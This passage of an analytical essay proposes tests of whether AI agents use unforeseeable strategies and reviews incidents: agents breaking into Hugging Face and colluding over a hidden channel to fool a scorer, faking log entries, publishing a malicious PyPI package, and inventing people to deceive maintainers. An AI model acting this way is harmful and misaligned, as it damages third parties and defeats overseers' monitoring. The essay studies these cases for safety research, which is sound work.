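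| AI-run firms with long plans win by the most, and the forecasters listed few of their strategies | The claim holds in an open-ended contest between firms |

With the models of late 2026, believers and sceptics would probably both bet on the firms led by people, given the candles and the forgotten lateness policy. A win for people now would therefore be weak evidence. Testers should start new groups of firms as better models appear and see whether the human managers' lead shrinks, and whether it then levels off or turns into a deficit.

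A cheaper version needs only the first kind of firm. Each time the managers want to reject their AI adviser's recommendation, a coin flip decides whether the firm follows the managers or the AI. After some months, the testers compare how the two sets of decisions turned out. A few hundred disagreements would show whether the managers' judgement still adds anything to the AI's. This method wouldn't test a plan that works only if the firm carries out every step, because the coin flips would keep interrupting it.

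## Reading real incidents for unforeseen strategy

Somebody has to design and pay for each test described so far. But AI agents have also broken into real organisations, in most known cases while a company was testing the agents. These incidents are poor experiments because nobody sealed forecasts beforehand or sent a human team against the same targets. But they happened outside any game, to people who hadn't agreed to take part, and the agents left long records.

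To compare incidents fairly, a reader can answer the same questions about each one. Researchers call such a list a coding sheet. For unforeseen strategy, seven questions seem enough:

1. What was the agent trying to do?
2. Which means did it use?
3. Had a published source described that means before the incident?
4. Who was surprised, and by what?
5. Did a misconfiguration open the way?
6. How did somebody notice?
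7. What stopped the agent, if anything did?

The published source must be older than the incident, to rule out hindsight. The sheet includes a question about misconfiguration because an agent that gets into a misconfigured system hasn't shown that it could break into a properly configured one. Two people should fill in the sheet separately, with "unknown" allowed as an answer, and then compare their answers.

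### Four cases

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company links to the Chinese state used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded with a handful.

The other three cases began as cybersecurity tests in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that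 Claude models had broken into three organisations. AISI then disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 test runs.

| | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Steal secrets for human operators | Get impossible tasks marked as solved | Find hidden text in a security exercise | Complete a simulated break-in |
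| Means | Standard hacking tools | Exposed passwords, unknown software flaws, a malicious dataset | Weak passwords, other well-known weaknesses, a malicious software package | Malicious code, fake identities, deceptive emails |
| Described before? | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Who was surprised? | Anthropic, by the speed of progress | OpenAI's leaders, by the agents' cooperation and escape | Anthropic and its testing partner, by the internet access | AISI, by the severity |
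| Misconfiguration? | None reported | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Noticed through | Anthropic's monitoring | Hugging Face's defences, then OpenAI's | A search of old logs | An alarm about outgoing data |
| Stopped by | Account bans, after some thefts | Mostly the end of the agents' runs, then Hugging Face | In one case, the agent itself | Wary people, then AISI |

### Which part was new?

An incident can be new in its technique, its scale, the way agents work together, or their motive. The claim about unforeseeable means mainly concerns technique. An attack that is new only in scale can do as much damage as one that uses a new technique, but defenders who know the technique at least know what to prepare for.

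The espionage campaign was new in scale. The attackers mostly used free, standard tools, and their own software connected those tools to Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and building an attack on it, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result. At peak times, Claude made several requests a second, far more than any human team could.

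People chose the targets and decided what to steal, so the campaign is weak evidence about AI as a strategist. Claude also claimed to have stolen passwords that didn't work and to have found secrets that turned out to be public, so the operators had to check its claims.

The breaches in Anthropic's tests were simpler. In two, Claude got in through basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords. In the third, Claude Mythos 5 read instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Security researchers had warned of this kind of trick for years.

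The AISI case also had a precedent. A Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. In 2024, programmers had discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, after accounts that were probably fake had pressured its maintainer. But AISI had never before seen an AI agent try to deceive real people in this way without being told to.

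The Hugging Face agents used several unreported software flaws, so a coder asking whether anyone had described those exact flaws must answer no. But looking for an unknown flaw in whatever blocks access to the internet is a standard plan. Defenders can prepare for it by limiting what an intruder can reach, without knowing which flaw the intruder will find.

One agent combined several ordinary public web services to carry stolen data out, which is a better candidate for a new technique. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI called this use of the services creative and unexpected.

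### What the Hugging Face agents were after

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to obtain a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. On 8 July one of them found a way to leave messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

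Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how an automated scorer they expected to face worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and inferred from it that the scorer would read their records and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. Early accounts, such as one by Fortune (2026), held that the agents were looking for answers to the test, but within hours of starting the board, the agents had found a way to calculate the correct flag for any task.

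An analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 expressed an interest in the scorer. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. These figures are approximate. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail.

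Hundreds of agents had broken into another company to deal with a scorer they thought would read their records, but OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

Mythos 5 made similar mistakes. In AISI's test, it attacked a software project apparently unrelated to its task. In Anthropic's test, it reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

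These agents carried out difficult steps well but badly misread their situation, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a superhuman strategist. Someone who believes the claim can reply that better models will make fewer such mistakes. Anthropic's third case offers slight support for this, because the newest of the three models worked out that its target was real and stopped. But that was a single run, and Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from it.

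### Agents that worked together

Of everything the agents did, their cooperation is the most likely to be new. They set up mailboxes, and rules for pausing or vetoing one another's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they added cryptographic signatures. One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, however long it ran.

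Earlier, we treated two plans as the same strategy if the same preparation would stop both. By that rule, cooperation between supposedly isolated agents is a separate strategy, because changing every stolen password would not have prevented it, but closing the channel between the agents might have.

But it was less spontaneous than it looks. OpenAI's agents had begun leaving notes in the same software store in May, when one asked if any other agent could supply a missing file. While that earlier message board existed, OpenAI trained the research model that later led the July attack. One researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings.

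### Had anyone predicted it?

Experts had foreseen parts of it. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, published in March 2026, lists stealing cloud passwords, hiding behind a network of relays and launching extra copies among the things such agents might do. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) that he already had a name, "genie behavior", for the pattern he saw in AISI's case.

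Both descriptions are too broad to count as forecasts of a particular strategy. Launching copies of yourself is different from finding a thousand strangers and organising them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Platformer, wrote that readers would have dismissed the events as "too on the nose" if someone had posted them as fiction. His remark suggests that people who worry about AI could easily have imagined the events but would not have thought them likely so soon. Nobody seems to have published a probability for them beforehand.

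OpenAI's own records were the best predictor of the Hugging Face breach. In May its agents had used the software store to reach the internet and tried passwords that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. On 27 June a security alarm went off, and the staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board. They advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

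Someone who had read those records in early July could have listed most of what the agents later did. OpenAI's leaders were surprised because this information hadn't reached them, which is a common failure in large organisations and has little to do with how clever the agents were. A coder should therefore record who was surprised and what they had been told.

AISI says it did not anticipate the extent and severity of its agents' behaviour. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) called the behaviour "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off safeguards against misuse. But he wrote this after the event, so it can't count as a prediction.

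### Open doors

Misconfigurations contributed to all three test incidents. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. One fictional target had the same name as a real company's web address, so when Claude couldn't reach the simulated company, it attacked the real one.

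AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, but in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without breaking the rules. Faulty instructions can't fully explain the rule-breaking, since some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed.

Agents at OpenAI used a cloud account that a customer of the company Modal had left open to anyone on the internet, as Modal's technology chief confirmed in a statement quoted by Willison. Their target, Hugging Face, was also unusually exposed because its business involves running models and code from strangers. Martin Alderson, a commentator whom Willison also quotes, says this gives it "an enormous attack surface". Breaking into Hugging Face was still an achievement, but it is weak evidence of how the same agents would do against a well-defended bank.

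### Which incidents become known

People can report only the incidents that somebody noticed, and newspapers prefer the strange ones. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents in a year and conceal 20 of them. If people notice 80% of the open incidents but only 10% of the concealed ones, they will know of 66. Two of those, or 3%, will involve concealment, compared with 20% of all incidents. Now suppose ten of the 66 are strange, and newspapers cover nine of those but only one in ten of the others. Strange incidents will then make up about 60% of the coverage but only 15% of the known incidents.

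Both effects are visible in the real cases. Anthropic reached two of its three victims before publishing, and neither had noticed anything. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May, but the attack was not disclosed at the time. Willison wrote about it in September. On the other side, the law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators wondered whether the companies were staging publicity stunts to show off powerful products. Nothing in the investigations supports this, but a company does have less to gain from publicising a dull failure.

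Disclosure dates can also mislead. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all disclosed incidents within about two weeks, partly because one disclosure led others to search for their own. Anthropic's earliest case dated from April and OpenAI's first warning signs from May, so the timing of the disclosures doesn't show that agents suddenly changed in July.

Selection can also distort the account of a single incident. Wijk and colleagues couldn't read 70,000 messages themselves, so they had AI agents pick out interesting passages. They warn that this may have made the attackers look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

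Even rates are hard to compare. Anthropic found six runs that reached real victims among 141,006, or one in 23,501. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, a rate about 1,900 times as high. Much of the difference must come from the tests, because all of AISI's agents had internet access and AISI also counted unsuccessful attempts. Rates also varied by model. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The runs were not independent either, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

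### "We would not have seen it"

Even if believers are right that a truly superior agent would never appear in an incident report, the absence of such an agent from the reports can't be evidence for the claim. Seeing nothing is equally probable whether or not a perfectly hidden operation exists, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

Sceptics can't treat a lack of reported incidents as reassuring when nobody was in a position to notice them, but this doesn't make the believer's case any stronger.

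An operation may go unnoticed because of inattention rather than brilliant concealment. The victims in the Anthropic case missed attacks that used basic techniques. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents at OpenAI often planned how to get past automatic security checks but rarely considered hiding from people. Even so, OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, though Hugging Face had announced the break-in by 16 July.

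### What complete logs could add

Finding no evidence of a hidden operation is informative when somebody has searched a place where it would have left traces. Suppose auditors would find 70% of such operations. If one exists, there is a 30% chance that the audit finds nothing, compared with 100% if none exists. A clean audit therefore cuts the odds of a hidden operation to 30% of what they were.

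Testers can estimate the auditors' success rate by planting records of invented operations among the real logs and counting how many the auditors find. If the auditors find 14 of 20, the rate is about 70%. It would probably be lower against a very capable agent, which might hide its operations in ways the people inventing the examples didn't think of.

Auditors can also use complete logs to estimate how common an event is. If they check a random sample of 3,000 runs and find no hidden operation, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 contains one, assuming they would have spotted any that were there. If they would spot only 70% of hidden operations, the limit is about one in 700. Complete logs include dull and failed attempts as well as striking successes, so coders could fill in the sheet for a fair sample and find out how often the agents' methods had been described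 before.

All of this depends on the logs being accurate. At OpenAI, about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained at least one faked entry, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The agents were testing ways to fool a scorer they imagined. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes but couldn't rule out subtler ones. Companies should therefore keep a second copy of each log where the agents can't reach it, and compare it with records from the network and from any victims.

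Audits also need time and reliable readers. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 on computing in six days, and they couldn't be sure that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, hadn't misled them. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. AISI is checking its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

### An incident that would count strongly

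The strongest evidence for the claim would be a success against alert defenders, by a means that experts had seen beforehand and judged unworkable. The defenders' alertness would rule out explanations such as an open door or an ignored alarm. Because the experts had rejected the plan after seeing it, its success would be evidence of strong uncontainability, not just of a failure of imagination.

None of the four cases comes close to a contest with alert defenders. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but most had stopped more than a day earlier, probably because something unrelated ended their runs. The agent in AISI's tests came nearest to such a contest, and it lost. A member of the public who suspected its code opened it on an isolated system, and a maintainer refused to accept it. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second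 invented person to support the denial, but this failed. This is mild evidence for the sceptic, though AISI says the margin was narrow in several places.

Suppose a believer gives a 10% chance that an incident of the strong kind will come to light in the next two years, and a sceptic gives 0.5%. The odds on the believer's view would rise by a factor of 20 if one did, and fall by about a tenth if none did.

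After an apparent success, investigators would still have to find out how experts would have judged the plan beforehand. Agents often write down their plans before they act, so the logs may contain a dated version that investigators could show experts in a recognition test. Investigators could also repeat the attack several times on a simulated cyber range to check whether it had worked by luck.

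Whoever reports an incident would have to run the recognition test before publishing the report. The chain of web services that OpenAI called creative would make a good first case, but the company described it in detail in August, so the specialists best able to judge it have probably read about it.

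## Fixing thresholds in advance and combining the results

Nobody had agreed beforehand what an attack like the one on Hugging Face would show about AI strategy, so each side could interpret it as it liked. Before a planned test, the two sides can write down what each possible result would mean. People have tried this in other disputes about AI, with mixed success.

### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano were arguing about whether AI would improve gradually or in sudden jumps. They looked for a nearer-term question on which they disagreed and found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. Christiano published the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to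 2025. Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%.

Both men thought a gold unlikely, so a gold would be much stronger evidence than no gold. Yudkowsky's probability for a gold was twice Christiano's, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2, or one bit of evidence. The probability of no gold was 92% for Christiano and 84% for Yudkowsky, a ratio of only 1.1, or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano recorded both figures in advance.

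He also wrote down that a gold would raise his probability that powerful AI would transform the world by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. These changes multiply the odds by 2 and 2.3, which are the implied likelihood ratios. A silver or bronze medal would change neither probability.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. A prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", with Christiano's confirmation.

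The public challenge behind the bet required the AI to be open source before the contest began, but OpenAI's model was an experimental one that the company hadn't released. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that he was forecasting the technical capability whether or not anyone published the code. Otherwise, the two men could have argued about whether the result counted. It also helped that Christiano had said a gold in only some of the years, without solving the hardest problem, would shift his view in the same direction, but by less.

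The bet did less to settle the larger dispute. One reader objected that nobody should double their trust in Yudkowsky relative to Christiano because of it, since neither man had studied the question for long. Christiano agreed and described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. After the result, another reader admitted to having lost track of which worldviews had produced the disagreement. The terms of a bet should therefore record each side's reasons as well as its numbers.

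### What would change a sceptic's mind

Good questions are harder to find when the dispute is about the end of the century. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought specialists and superforecasters together to discuss threats to humanity, and rewarded them for sharing their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

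The institute then tried an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree beforehand on what evidence should change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. Most of the answers were due by 2030. The median estimate began at 0.1% among the sceptics and 25% among the concerned participants.

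The best question for bringing the camps together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, but a "yes" would raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, a likelihood ratio of about 10. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to just under 23% if the answer was "no". On average, learning the answer should close about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

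This figure is small partly because a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 1%. For the same reason, a confident sceptic can't consistently think any test is likely to convert them, but they can still say how far a surprising result would move them.

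A precise question with a deadline can also be useless. Six of the proposed cruxes, including whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year, would not have changed the median participant's estimate in either camp. Each camp's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Concerned participants would drop to 6% if three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, while the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. Deferring to trusted researchers is reasonable when forecasting, but it makes a poor test because those researchers would still need evidence of their own.

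The participants were judging AI's motives as well as its abilities, so these figures don't carry over to the claim about strategy, but the method does. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a similar collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that looking for an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to a test of something peripheral. Believers and sceptics might likewise easily agree to test an AI at a board game, because the result would do little to threaten either side's position.

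### Terms for one test

One participant in the 2023 study complained that the answer to a question depended so much on who was judging that any forecast was "essentially meaningless". Good terms name the judges. For the exercise in which AI and human attackers try to break into the same network, the two sides might agree to the following:

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| System | One version of one model, with fixed tools and a fixed budget |
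| Measured skill | At least 200 Elo points above the human attackers, on other networks with unprepared defenders |
| Experts | 20 security professionals, ten chosen by each side, who each list up to 20 attacks with probabilities |
| Incentives | A fee, plus a bonus for accurate probabilities |
| Size | 200 rounds for each combination of attackers and defenders, with no early stopping |
| Raises confidence | The AI keeps at least 75% of its edge against prepared defenders |
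| Lowers confidence | The AI keeps 25% or less |
| Judges | One chosen by each side and a third chosen by those two, none of whom knows which attackers were human |

To rule out the excuse that a losing system wasn't smart enough, the testers run the exercise only if the model reaches 200 points.

The testers need enough rounds to distinguish results at the two thresholds. Suppose the AI's true edge is 241 Elo points with or without preparation, as in the earlier example of outcome A. With 50 rounds for each combination, the measured share of the edge that it keeps would have a standard error of about 46 percentage points, almost as large as the gap between the thresholds. With 200 rounds for each combination, the standard error would fall to about 23 points, but this would require 800 rounds in all, so the testers may have to shorten each round or accept weaker evidence.

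### Thresholds for the five predictions

The thresholds below are proposals, and either side may have good reasons to change them before a test begins.

| Prediction | Measurement | Raises confidence in the claim | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Experts' coverage rates for five systems of different skill | The more skilled system has the lower rate in at least 9 of the 10 pairs | It does in 5 pairs or fewer |
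| Quality | Slope of results, relative to forecasts, against surprisal over 100 games | At least +0.05 points per bit | Zero or negative |
| Handicap | Break-even share of resources for three systems, each 200 Elo points apart | Each step cuts the share by at least 40% | The last step cuts it by less than 10% |
| Preparation | Share of the AI's edge that survives prepared defenders | At least 75% | 25% or less |
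| Transfer | AI-run firms against firms led by people in 50 markets over three years | The AI-run firms win at least 33 markets, and forecasters had listed under half their strategies | They win 25 or fewer, or forecasters had listed at least 80% of their strategies |

If coverage were unrelated to skill, the believer's result in the first row would still occur about 4% of the time. The thresholds for handicap come from comparing shares that halve steadily, as a believer might expect, with shares that level off at around a third.

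A believer could object to the row on transfer, because current models would probably lose. To address this, the terms could require the AI to beat experienced managers in one-month contests before the three-year test starts. A sceptic could ask for thresholds on the recognition test as well, for example that a score below 60% would raise confidence in strong uncontainability and a score above 80% would lower it.

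Many results will fall between the thresholds, so each side should give a probability for every band. Suppose the believer gives a 50% chance that the AI keeps at least 75% of its edge, 30% that it keeps between 25% and 75%, and 20% that it keeps 25% or less. The sceptic gives 20%, 40% and 40%. The likelihood ratios for the three results are 2.5, 0.75 and 0.5. Each side's probabilities must add up to 100%, so neither can claim every possible result as support.

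### Combining three results

Suppose an observer starts with odds of 1 to 4 on the claim, or a probability of 20%, and the testers run three of the tests. Coverage falls steadily as skill rises, with a likelihood ratio of 3. Prepared defenders take away most of the AI's edge, which has a ratio of 0.5. The AI also does better than forecast after its most surprising moves, with a ratio of 2. If the three results are independent, the observer can multiply:

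1/4 × 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3/4

Odds of 3 to 4 are a probability of 43%, so the observer's confidence has more than doubled.

But if the same experts made the forecasts for coverage and for quality, one fault in the panel could produce both results even if the claim is false. For example, experts who hadn't kept up with recent AI systems would fail to list the newest system's strategies and would also forecast scores that were too low for it.

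To allow for this, the observer has to ask how probable the quality result was *given* the coverage result. Say that both results have a 60% chance if the claim is true, whatever happens in the other test. If the claim is false, the coverage result has a 20% chance and the quality result 30%, which gives the ratios of 3 and 2. However, once the experts have done badly on coverage, the observer suspects that they are out of date. The chance of the quality result under a false claim rises to 60%, the same as under a true one. Its ratio falls to 1, and the two results together deserve only 3:

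1/4 × 3 × 0.5 = 3/8

That is a probability of 27%. Most of the apparent rise in confidence came from counting one weakness in the panel twice.

Repeating a test with the same experts doesn't remove the risk that they are out of date. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the panel is so out of date that any strong system would surprise it. Then even if the claim is false, there is at least a 20% chance that every repetition favours it, so even a thousand successes in a row can't have a likelihood ratio above 5. Multiplying a ratio of 3 for each of ten repetitions, as if they were independent, would give 59,049. Adding a second panel with separate training and its own 20% chance of being out of date would raise the limit to 25.

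Tests that use the same model have a similar limit. The model may have seen some of the tasks during training, or it may have a hidden weakness like KataGo's blindness to rings of stones. Either could affect every test of that model, and perhaps tests of later versions too.

Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask their participants what they would believe if several cruxes came true together, so nobody knows how much the cruxes' effects overlap. Five tests with three possible results each have 243 combinations of results, too many for anyone to consider carefully, but there are only ten pairs of tests. Testers could ask for joint forecasts on the pairs that share a model, a panel or a judge.

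### When the two sides choose different ratios

The believer is best placed to estimate how probable a result is if the claim is true, and the sceptic how probable it is if the claim is false. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives the likelihood ratio. The Olympiad bet worked roughly like this, with Yudkowsky giving 16% and Christiano 8%. A bonus for accurate probabilities gives both sides a reason to be honest.

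The two sides may still disagree about each other's numbers. The sceptic might say that the believer's theory never implied a 60% chance of the coverage result, and that the believer chose the figure to make success look impressive. In that case, before the test, each side should publish its own pair of probabilities for every result.

In the example, the believer gives the coverage and quality results a joint ratio of 3 and the preparation result 0.5, which raises the observer's probability from 20% to 27%. If the sceptic's ratios are 1.5 and 0.4, their product is 0.6, which lowers the observer's probability to 13%. The two sides then disagree about whether the evidence as a whole supports the claim. But the published figures show that they nearly agree about the preparation test and differ by a factor of two about the panel. The obvious next step is to repeat the coverage test with better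 experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute set a useful precedent by publishing the data for the 2023 study, *adversarial-collab*. The data list each participant's camp and conditional forecasts under an alias, so anyone can redo the calculations with different assumptions.

Some judges may feel unable to name a single ratio. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that our uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance, and that a single probability can hide this. It gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on up to three others. The chance of rolling a star is then between 1/6 and 4/6. A judge could likewise say that a result deserves a ratio between 1.5 and 3. If the observer would reach the same conclusion at both ends of the range, disagreement over the exact ratio doesn't matter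 for now.

### How agreed terms fail

People can move a threshold once they know the result. Christiano gave Yudkowsky a last chance to revise his forecast and then treated it as fixed. Christiano's terms also included a rule for choosing the hardest Olympiad problem, and readers pointed out that it might select one that was hard for people but easy for a machine. He said he would accept losing credit if that happened, though he would consider it partly a technicality. Testers should likewise keep a flawed threshold and note the flaw rather than repair it afterwards.

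Stopping early is harder to notice. Suppose testers use the usual 5% significance level but check the results after each of five equal batches and stop as soon as they look significant. The chance of a false alarm grows from 5% to about 14%. Likelihood ratios are less affected, because a ratio calculated from all the data means the same thing whatever made the testers stop. Even so, if the claim is false, the ratio may have up to a one in three chance of reaching 3 at some point, so a tester who waits for that and then announces success will mislead anyone who doesn't look at the number. Laboratories can also cancel a test that is going badly and never mention it. A public register of planned tests would at least show which ones were never reported.

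A company that grades its own system has an interest in the grade. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI evaluated its own Olympiad model, under what it described as the same rules as the human contestants. The result was convincing because the problems were public and had known answers. Few tests of strategy will have either advantage. People without a product to sell are also poor judges of their own success. Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to check the predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made in a 1999 book. His record was surprisingly good, but his own assessment of it was very inaccurate.

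Forecasters have also underestimated AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win its first Math Olympiad gold in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. If a panel underrates a system in this way, the system can seem to win by unforeseeable means when it is only stronger than the panel thought.

Replacing experts with superforecasters probably wouldn't help. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Testers also can't just add a few points for AI to every forecast, because forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with language models would succeed in the laboratory trial.

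A better remedy is to give the panel the system's measured skill and recent results before asking for forecasts. Testers can then include control tasks in which the method is fixed and only the level of performance is uncertain, such as solving a standard type of security problem within an hour. If the experts underestimate the system by 15 points on the control tasks and by 16 points when it can choose its own strategy, its strategies have added almost nothing to their error. If they underestimate it by 40 points when it can choose, they have missed something about its methods as well as its strength.
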